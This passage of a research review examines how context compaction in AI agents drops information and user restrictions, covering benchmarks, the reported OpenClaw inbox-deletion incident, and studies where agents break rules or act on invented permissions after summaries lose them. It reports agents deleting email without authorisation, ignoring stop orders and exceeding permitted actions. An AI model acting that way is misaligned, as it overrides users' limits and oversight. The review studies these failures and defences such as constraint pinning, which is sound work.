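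| Repairs: files as they were at the cut, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Repairs: files as they were at the cut, with a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Searches: no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Searches: with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

On repair tasks, the files preserved much of the agent's progress. After the latest cut, an agent that restarted from the original files had few steps left and fixed only 15.6% of the bugs. An agent with the partly edited files but no record of the earlier work fixed 71.9%, and adding the summary raised that by 14.2 percentage points. Repairs were also easier after late cuts because little work remained. After the 75% cut, 41% of the successful repairs took no more than two further steps.

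The agent completed 86.9% of repairs when the first run had changed a file before the cut, and 53.0% when it hadn't. When an agent has found the faulty line but not yet edited it, its progress exists only in the conversation, much as it does during a web search.

A web search leaves nothing on disk, so the summary is the only record of which leads the agent has followed and ruled out. The summary raised the success rate by 26 to 27 percentage points at every cut. Even so, the rate fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest, when the agent had more findings to lose.

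Salle and colleagues cite an older experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 summarised its context. The agent scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark but 0.1 on one whose answers depended on almost every line of the input. A summary can preserve a few important facts, but it loses much of the detail that the second benchmark required.

### How well do current models write the summary?

In CompAct-Bench, the same agent continues each type of task, so differences between models come mainly from their summaries. The table shows the share of tasks finished after each model's compaction:

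| Model that wrote the summary | Searches | Repairs | Workspace tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3% | 72.4% | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| HY3 | 44.3% | 72.9% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2% | 76.0% | 40.0% | 57.0% |
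| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2% | 77.1% | 32.0% | 54.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9% | 75.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2% | 70.8% | 16.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6% | 66.7% | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |

The gap between the best and worst models is larger than chance would explain, but the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 62.0% to 74.5%, which includes the scores of both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The workspace scores are based on only 25 tasks.

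CompAct-Bench includes only tasks that the agent reliably solves without compaction, so compaction could hardly improve its results. Those results therefore don't show that compaction makes agents fail four tasks in ten in general. Summarising raised accuracy in the web-search tests by Xia and colleagues, which included questions that agents had been getting wrong or giving up on.

The step limit also makes CompAct-Bench harder. More than nine in ten failed runs on each type of task had used all their steps, and some might have succeeded with a few more steps. The limit comes from a single successful run, so even an agent with the full history might sometimes exceed it.

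The histories were often much shorter than those that real harnesses compact. Anthropic's threshold compaction, for example, can't start below 50,000 tokens, but the average repair had produced only 2,300 tokens before the earliest cut, so the summary had to fit in about 230. The workspace tasks had more realistic histories, with averages of 41,000 to 90,000 tokens before the cut, and their success rate was the lowest of all, at 32% on average. So the short histories don't explain all of the losses.

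### Repeated work

When a summary loses information about progress, the agent often repeats work. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the errors in each summary and the agent's later behaviour, then checked a sample of the labels by hand. In 54.8% of the failed runs, the agent repeated work that was already complete. Repetition was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary had left out an important fact, and 13.8 points more common when it had misreported what was done or still to do. In nearly all failed runs, the agent tried to reconstruct missing information, and it often used up its steps doing so.

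A summary could also mislead the agent into stopping early. Among failed runs that ended before the step limit, 56.7% had a summary that presented an unconfirmed guess as fact, compared with 46.0% of failed runs that ran out of steps. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a bad summary leads to failure.

Compaction sometimes saves work. In one search, an agent spent 145 steps looking for the publisher of an article about a literary critic. The critic, Chinua Achebe, and the article had both appeared in its search results, but it hadn't followed up on either. GPT-5.6 Sol included both in its summary and marked them as unconfirmed. The agent that continued from this summary checked them and answered in three steps, while the original run had needed another 49. Most of the other models' summaries didn't name the article, but agents using them still found the answer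 in 9 to 30 steps.

Agents can also repeat themselves even when the summary is good. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involve finding and combining data from files, databases, documents and the web. Compaction was unusually frequent, with the model rewriting a short working memory after every step. This memory contained the goal, finished work, computed values with their evidence, and open questions. Most models kept 92 to 100% of the computed values at each rewrite on DataClaw, a set of business questions about messy company data.

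Each rewrite takes an extra model call, so a run with the same number of steps would make nearly twice as many calls. In practice, runs made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many. Prompts stayed much shorter, but costs rose because the model had to write out its memory at every step, and each new version prevented the provider from reusing its cache.

Sourati and colleagues grouped the models by how they behaved without compaction:

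| Usual behaviour | Models | Change in accuracy with compaction | Cost with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates the data | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −2.0 points | 1.2 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +0.3 points | 1.4 times |
| Often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | −1.2 points | 1.8 times |

Some individual effects were larger than the averages. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points on DataClaw when compaction was the only technique added. The two models that often gave up lost 8 points on short tasks, where there was little context to shorten and each rewrite could drop something useful.

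Those two models also got stuck in long, repetitive runs 23% of the time instead of 11%, mostly fetching information that a rewrite had dropped. But for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of repeated actions checked a value that was still in memory. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. It recorded its answer by the ninth call, then used about 300 more actions to verify it. On DataClaw, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 calls, which never happened without compaction.

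A more complete summary might stop an agent from fetching the same data again, but it wouldn't stop GPT-5.5 from checking an answer it already has. A harness could instead limit repeated actions.

Salle and colleagues saw similar loops on PaperBench. In the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its time rerunning the same tests and rereading files. Each repetition adds text and brings the next compaction closer, so frequent compaction may partly result from an agent's difficulties as well as cause them.

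### Rules that exist only in the conversation

An agent can reread a file, but it cannot recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation if the summary leaves it out. ProgramBench has three such rules in its opening message. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. The losses add up because each summary draws on the last one, as with Anthropic's threshold compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though they were explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist.

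Salle and colleagues also looked at real sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents. From 44 sessions with compaction, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 269 constraints and check each against the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share that the summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
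| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop feature requirements. A user's "delete nothing until I confirm" is one of the kinds of instruction more likely to be lost. With a second judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall loss was higher, at 24.5%, but the broad pattern was the same.

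Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. A feature requirement is part of the remaining work and may also be visible in the code. A ban on touching a folder doesn't help the agent take its next step, so it is easier to leave out.

When a summary drops a rule, the agent doesn't necessarily break it. In ProgramBench, agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of those where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, among rules that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the others. Both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction. It would take controlled tests to establish how much harm dropping rules causes.

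An ordinary benchmark score may not show that harm. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run that broke a rule, average scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the original scores stayed flat. Longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to cheat, so this doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations.

### Task type, model strength or window size?

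According to all three studies, agents may repeat work after compaction, and an average score can hide large differences between tasks and models. Task type is the best-supported explanation for those differences. In CompAct-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 continued both searches and repairs, but later cuts made searches harder and repairs easier. Keeping work in files doesn't protect every agent, since GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on PaperBench with frequent compaction even though agents there also keep their code on disk.

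Task completion after compaction depends on the strength of both the model that writes the summary and the model that continues from it, which may be the same model. The range from 46.0% to 68.5% in CompAct-Bench shows how much the model writing the summary matters. The Haiku experiment shows that the continuing model matters too, since similar summaries worked well for Claude Opus 4.6 and badly for GPT-5.4. Using two models from the same provider may help but doesn't guarantee good results. GPT-5.5 Codex finished 20% of the workspace tasks when it continued from GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 56% when it continued from Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

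In the tests by Sourati and colleagues, the three models that investigated most carefully had the best accuracy without compaction and the largest average loss with it. GPT-6 Astra lost 8.1 points on written reports. Compaction tended to do the most harm where the agent would otherwise have built up a long, useful history, so it may harm careful agents more.

The evidence that window size explains the losses is weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex had the smallest window in its comparison, but every model compacted at the same token counts, and 160,000 tokens is only 40% of its window. The number of compactions doesn't explain its losses either, because GPT-5.4 maintained its performance even after sixteen or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models write better summaries, or that training with million-token windows gives models more practice at resuming after compaction, but they couldn't separate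 the two explanations. In CompAct-Bench, compaction hurt performance even when the history would have fitted easily into a modern model's window.

Window size matters more when the full history won't fit. On tasks that combine database queries with web search, GLM-4.7-Flash gained 7.1 points from compaction where its history had overflowed the window and only 0.9 points where it hadn't, though even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

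## Do a user's restrictions survive compaction?

Salle and colleagues found that summaries often drop a user's instructions about what to leave alone, but their data couldn't settle whether agents then break those instructions more often. Experiments can test this more directly, because the researcher chooses the rule and can check whether the summary kept it. In these experiments, agents do break rules that a summary has dropped. How often a summary drops a rule depends on the model that writes the summary, the prompt, the summary's length and where the user stated the rule.

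### The deleted inbox

The best-known real case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. On February 23, 2026, she posted on X that she had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete email from her inbox.

The public record consists of Yue's posts and her screenshots of the chat, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer that hosted it and ended its processes.

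Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, and it lists a single news report.

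Yue herself attributed the deletions to compaction. She wrote that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when it happened. This is plausible, but none of these reports includes the compaction summary. The agent apologised and admitted breaking her rule, but a model can do that after reading the user's complaint, whatever the cause was.

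Yue also thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed them from the agent's files, which would be another possible cause. A rule lost in compaction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after two new orders to stop, though the model may not have received those orders while it was working. OpenClaw writes its summaries to a session file, so someone with that file could probably check whether the rule was missing from the summary.

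In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate the failure. They gave a mailbox of 460 emails to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A script then sent a message, such as "Keep going," that did not authorise any deletions.

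The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 20 runs. The researchers then continued each run five times from its summary, varying the wording of the scripted message, and the agent deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations. Five of the 20 summaries had kept the ban. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 continuations from summaries without the ban, compared with 2 of the 25 from summaries that kept it.

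Repeating the ban in the first message after compaction reduced the deletions to 13 in 100, so the missing rule caused many of them but probably not all. In one published example, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email, which a reminder might not fully undo. In another run, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is possible, but not that it is what happened to her. It also had no comparison in which the agent kept its full history, so some of the deletions might have happened only because the agent was further into the task.

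### What happens when the rule is gone?

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across seven models. Each test session starts with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After several ordinary tasks, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

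The study covers nine rules and 1,323 sessions under seven conditions. Three of the conditions show the basic effect:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
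| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

With the full history, no agent ever did what the rule forbids. After one compaction, agents did so in 30% of sessions on average. In a larger test of five of the models, the share rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 43.

Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it. Chen infers that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, because the summary presents the pending task as normal. But each model had only 27 sessions per condition, and DeepSeek's 16 violations after compaction, compared with 10 when it had no rule, could be due to chance.

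The 30% average also depends on the length of the summary, and Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. In a separate test, agents broke the rule in 7% of sessions when the limit was 300 words and in 28% when it was 15. The summaries in Anthropic's own examples are thousands of tokens long, so a single compaction there may well lose fewer rules. But long sessions are compacted repeatedly, and in Chen's tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

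### Does losing the rule cause the violation?

In the central comparison, Chen sorts the compacted sessions by whether the summary still contained the rule, as judged by another model. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing.

These sessions come from five of the seven models, and two thirds of them also contained hostile text, so they aren't typical of ordinary compaction. The split is also only a correlation. A model that writes careful summaries may be careful in other ways, and a rule may be more likely to survive in tasks where the agent would have behaved well anyway.

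Other tests in the paper change only the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations, at least at that modest length.

Chen then had three models continue from each other's summaries, on the five rules that come from company policy:

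| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continued | GLM continued | Claude continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. It broke the rule in more than half of its sessions when given a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary determines the outcome, but this is too strong, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model continued the session. The figures are rough, with 15 sessions for each pairing of models, but a cautious agent apparently makes up for some of what a summary leaves out.

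*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. The researchers gave five models, four of which Chen hadn't tested, simulated office and engineering tasks that could always be finished in a permitted way. Agents exceeded the limits on what they were allowed to do in none of the 100 runs where the compacted history kept those limits, but in 87 of the 100 runs where the researchers had removed them from the summary.

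The two studies are strong evidence that removing a rule from an agent's context can cause violations, but much weaker evidence of how many violations to expect in practice. Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so 87% is the violation rate once a rule is gone and doesn't measure how often compaction removes one. In both studies, the researchers also made sure the agent had a chance to break the rule. In ordinary work that chance may never come, which could be why Salle and colleagues found only a small and uncertain difference between rules that summaries kept and rules they dropped.

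### Company policies and safety norms

The nine rules in Chen's study are of two kinds. Five are soft, meaning that the forbidden action would be normal and helpful if the organisation hadn't ruled it out. Four are hard safety norms that models often follow without being told. The table shows how much more often agents broke each rule after compaction than with the full history:

| Rule | Kind | Increase in violations |
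|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Soft | 67 points |
| Don't email people outside the company | Soft | 62 points |
| Send status reports through the set channel | Soft | 43 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | Soft | 43 points |
| Deploy only in one region | Soft | 33 points |
| Don't delete production data | Hard | 14 points |
| Don't read secret keys | Hard | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Hard | 0 points |
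| Don't turn off audit logging | Hard | 0 points |

The average increase was 50 points for soft rules and 6 for hard ones. Chen describes the effect as 8.3 times as large for soft rules, but that ratio is unreliable because agents broke the hard rules only about five times in total. The effect is still clearly larger for soft rules. A simple explanation is that an agent that has lost the rule about customers' personal data can still rely on its training, but it can't know from training that one company bans emails to outside lawyers.

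A safety test that covers only dangerous actions could therefore miss the problem. Yue's rule was also soft, because many users want an email assistant to delete old newsletters.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. In a test of three models on the soft rules, violations rose by 50 points after compaction when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when a tool returned it. They didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that compaction left alone. The system prompt is the obvious place for a rule known before the session starts, but users often think of a restriction partway through, and most can't edit that prompt.

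### Pinning the rule outside the summary

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately from the text being summarised, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

With pinning, no agent in the main test broke a rule, whichever model it ran on. The agents didn't become overcautious either. When Chen gave three of them similar requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was unpinned but still in the full history. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was one of sixteen.

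Hostile text in the material an agent reads can worsen the loss of rules. Pinning withstood most of the hostile text Chen tried, but it doesn't establish who is allowed to change a rule. A model can't reliably distinguish a genuine change from a false one when both reach it as text. In the hardest test, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of sessions, which fell to 10% when the rule was labelled with its source. Chen argues that fixing this would take a separate, trusted channel for changing rules, outside the text the model reads.

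Some providers' APIs also make pinning awkward. With threshold compaction at Anthropic or OpenAI, the client can't, by default, insert the rule before the model's next step. If the client uses Anthropic's option to pause, or requests the compaction itself, it can add the rule as a new message after the compacted history.

Finding the rules is the harder practical problem. Pinning works only on a rule the harness can identify and quote, and users tend to mention restrictions in passing, in the middle of a request.

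### Which restrictions do summaries keep?

Wang and colleagues call this kind of instruction a side constraint. It governs how the agent should do its task, and it applies until the user changes it or its scope ends. To measure how many survive compaction, they built a test suite called CONPACT that uses 15 constraints they wrote, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units.

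The researchers added one constraint at a time to a user's message in a long history, had a model or program compact that history, and asked GPT-5.4 whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the result. By default, the history was about 100,000 tokens long, and the constraint was in the first message, introduced with "For the rest of this session." A person checked 50 cases and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

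The histories cover three settings. For agent work, the researchers joined about seven recorded runs of Hermes Agent. For research, they used single long web-research runs, each with one user message at the start. For chat, they joined about 128 real ChatGPT conversations on related topics.

On average, only 17% of the constraints survived, but that average combines very different methods:

| What shortened the history | Agent work | Research | Chat |
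|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
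| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first two methods don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, the average would be about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on histories of 220,000 tokens and in fewer trials, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

The compaction prompt made a large difference. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default doesn't mention them. With GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt raised retention from 26% to 98% in research but lowered it from 28.3% to 6.7% in chat. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every lasting constraint. In chat, this raised retention from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3 and from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss, so a more explicit prompt helps but is far from reliable.

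The chat setting is probably harsher than real use, because a summariser could reasonably treat a constraint from the first of 128 joined conversations as out of date. But retention was also low in the research runs, which the researchers hadn't joined together at this length. It was low again in a further test on 126 restrictions that people had written in real software bug reports, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

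That is far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues measured in coding sessions. Most of the models in CONPACT are small, and at this length their summaries averaged well under 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for anything but the task. The 81% also includes many feature requirements, which summaries rarely drop. Neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues tested a current flagship model or the compaction that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI run on their own servers, so it is not known how often those services lose a user's restrictions.

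### Position and phrasing

A restriction in the user's opening message, a natural place for one, is the most likely to disappear. When gpt-oss summarised agent work with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the share kept from the first message to 59% but barely changed the share kept from the last. Wang and colleagues think the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary explains this pattern, since a shorter history brings early messages closer to that request.

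Retention in agent work was about 90% for histories of only 10,000 tokens. That seems to favour compacting early, but Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions, so their results don't show whether the gain would outweigh the losses from compacting more often.

Emphasis helped a little. With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt, 9.1% of plainly worded constraints survived in agent work. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 22.0%, stating that the constraint applied for the rest of the session raised it to 18.5%, and doing both raised it to 24.1%. Repetition also helped, mostly within the first ten repetitions, but few users would repeat an instruction ten times.

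The kind of constraint mattered less. Instructions about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, survived least often. Preferences between equally good options tended to survive most often, but even gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt kept only 36% of them on average.

### Extracting restrictions as the user states them

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the user's lasting instructions in a list separate from the summary. A second, small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model adds the instruction to the list as one sentence. The harness places the list after the summary at every compaction. Because the small model reads one short message at a time, it doesn't have to find a single sentence among 100,000 tokens of tool output.

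The list included 93.7% of the constraints in agent work, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Reading all the user messages in a history took at most 13 seconds.

To see whether this changed behaviour, the researchers asked gpt-oss a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. Guessing would give about 50%:

| What the model had in its context | Agent work | Research | Chat |
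|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary only | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Summary and the extractor's list | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| Summary and the original constraint | 98.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

In the second row, gpt-oss often ignored a constraint stated 100,000 tokens earlier even when it had the complete history, so compaction may not be the only reason agents break rules. Chen's agents never broke a rule when they had the full history, but their histories were far shorter. With gpt-oss, a summary followed by a fresh copy of the rule worked much better than no compaction. Repeating the rules near the end of the prompt could therefore help the user more than delaying compaction.

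The extractor still misses some restrictions. It is weakest on limits to what the agent may do, the kind Yue gave, and caught 88.2% of these on average. It reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a project file. The tests don't measure how often it records an instruction that the user meant only for the current task.

Wang and colleagues also don't describe a step for removing constraints that the user has cancelled. The extractor adds new constraints and skips duplicates. If a user writes "delete nothing until I confirm" and later confirms, the list would still contain the ban. The agent might then refuse to act or ask again, which is annoying but safer than losing a ban that still applies.

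Even a perfect list of restrictions doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. In the inbox experiment, the agent received the exact ban again after compaction and still deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations. The two-answer test probably overstates how reliably an agent would comply over a long run with a delete tool.

### Permissions that the user never gave

A summary can also contain a rule or a permission that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models for this, using simulated tasks with an exact record of what the agent was allowed to do. Two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged, and a human check found real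 cases that they had rejected.

False permissions are the more dangerous error. In one case, a colleague approved renaming something and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still treated the approval as valid. The agent did the renaming in two of four runs from that summary, and in none after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across 120 runs from summaries with false permissions, the same replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu chose this pooled comparison after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

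Invented restrictions mostly waste time, because the agent asks for approval it doesn't need. Many seemed to come from one vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries containing an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, and the agents still asked for approval about as often when they needed it.

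Agents act on what their summaries contain. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The same paper reports that Hermes Agent puts a notice before every summary telling the model to treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions." The notice may stop an agent from following an instruction that the summariser made up, but it could also weaken a real restriction that the summary kept. Pinning and extraction avoid this conflict because the harness can present the summary as background and the user's rules as instructions.

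A harness can also directly enforce a user's restrictions on actions that can't be undone. The mailbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment carried out every deletion the agent asked for. If the harness had required the user's approval before running the delete tool, the 30 continuations with unauthorised deletions would have produced 30 requests for permission, whatever the summaries left out.

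## Why is it hard to tell afterwards whether a removal changed the result?

Suppose an agent deletes customer records after a compaction, and its developer finds the user's ban on deletion in the transcript but not in the summary. The agent probably couldn't read the ban when it acted, but it might have deleted the records even if it could. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b often ignored an instruction at the start of its history even when nothing had been removed.

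### Two histories, one summary

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, describe a logical limit on what a summary can preserve. Let H be a history and C(H) its compacted version. Because compaction loses detail, two different histories can have the same compacted version:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^100,000 possible histories of 100,000 tokens but only V^3,000 possible summaries of 3,000 tokens, so many histories must share a summary. Most of those histories are gibberish, but some sensible ones will differ in a detail that the summary leaves out.

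Suppose a user bans deletions in one conversation and never mentions them in another. Both summaries say only that the agent should copy the customer records and check the ones from March. The model then has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to delete something. You can't tell from its later answers whether the user banned deletions, unless a file or another source outside the summary still contains the ban.

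An evaluator has to check the original history to find out what the summary left out. An omission matters only if a later step depends on the missing information. Chai and colleagues point out that compaction requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need.

### A failure after compaction can have another cause

Agents compact long sessions, and hard tasks tend to produce long sessions. Suppose 100 easy tasks finish before compaction triggers and 90 of them succeed, while 100 hard tasks all trigger it and 40 succeed. The success rate of the compacted runs is 50 percentage points lower, even if compaction has no effect. Sometimes the failure comes before the compaction, as it did in most of the runs where Salle and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 break a rule.

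Reading the failed run may not help much, because losing the same information can look quite different from one model to another. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) built short artificial tasks in which an agent sees a fact early and later needs it to choose between ten options. One harness kept the full history, and another kept only the latest 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact.

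With the full history, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 200 runs. With the shorter history, it chose correctly in all 200 runs when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, which is close to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in none of its 200 runs with the shorter history and no way to look the fact up, because it never chose an option.

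A missing fact led one model to guess wrong and the other to give no answer. In 15 runs, gpt-6-luna succeeded without the fact, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent had every important fact. When the agent could look the fact up again, the only sign of the loss was an extra lookup. Lencevicius could identify the cause because both harnesses ran the same tasks.

### Branching from the same state

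A developer can run a similar test on a real session, starting from a copy saved just before the removal that includes the agent's files and the state of its tools. One branch continues with the full history and the other continues with the content removed, using the same model and settings. The developer runs each branch many times and compares how often they succeed.

Runs need to be repeated because a model's output is partly random. Lencevicius also tested agents on puzzle games, where two runs of the same game with the same configuration scored 58.17 and 18.11 out of 100. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise treats one run as a single random draw.

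If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two branches, each branch needs roughly this many runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the removal had no effect, the test would wrongly find one about 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the assumed size four times in five. For success rates of 60% and 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Smaller differences take many more runs:

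| Success with the full history | Success after the removal | Runs per branch |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 91 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 50% | About 1,560 |
| 52% | 50% | About 9,800 |

Lencevicius's game runs cost about $24 each, so 385 runs on each of two branches would cost about $18,500. A branch that starts partway through a task should cost less than a full run, but few developers would pay that much to explain one failure. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, so Ying and colleagues needed only 100 per condition to show that agents without their limits in context usually exceeded them.

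Even a completed test can show only that the removal raised the risk of failure, not that it caused a particular failure. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed with the full history and 50 of 100 succeed after the removal. If the removal never helps, it caused 10 of the 50 failures. But if it makes some runs succeed and others fail, it could have caused all 50 with the same totals. Removal does sometimes help, as when a summary in CompAct-Bench led an agent to the answer about Chinua Achebe in three steps instead of 49.

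A developer can learn about compaction in general by branching once from each of many tasks. Jarmak recommends comparing the results task by task, because this removes much of the variation due to task difficulty. If 20% of tasks succeed only with the full history and 10% succeed only after compaction, about 234 pairs of runs are enough to detect the ten-point difference in success rate.

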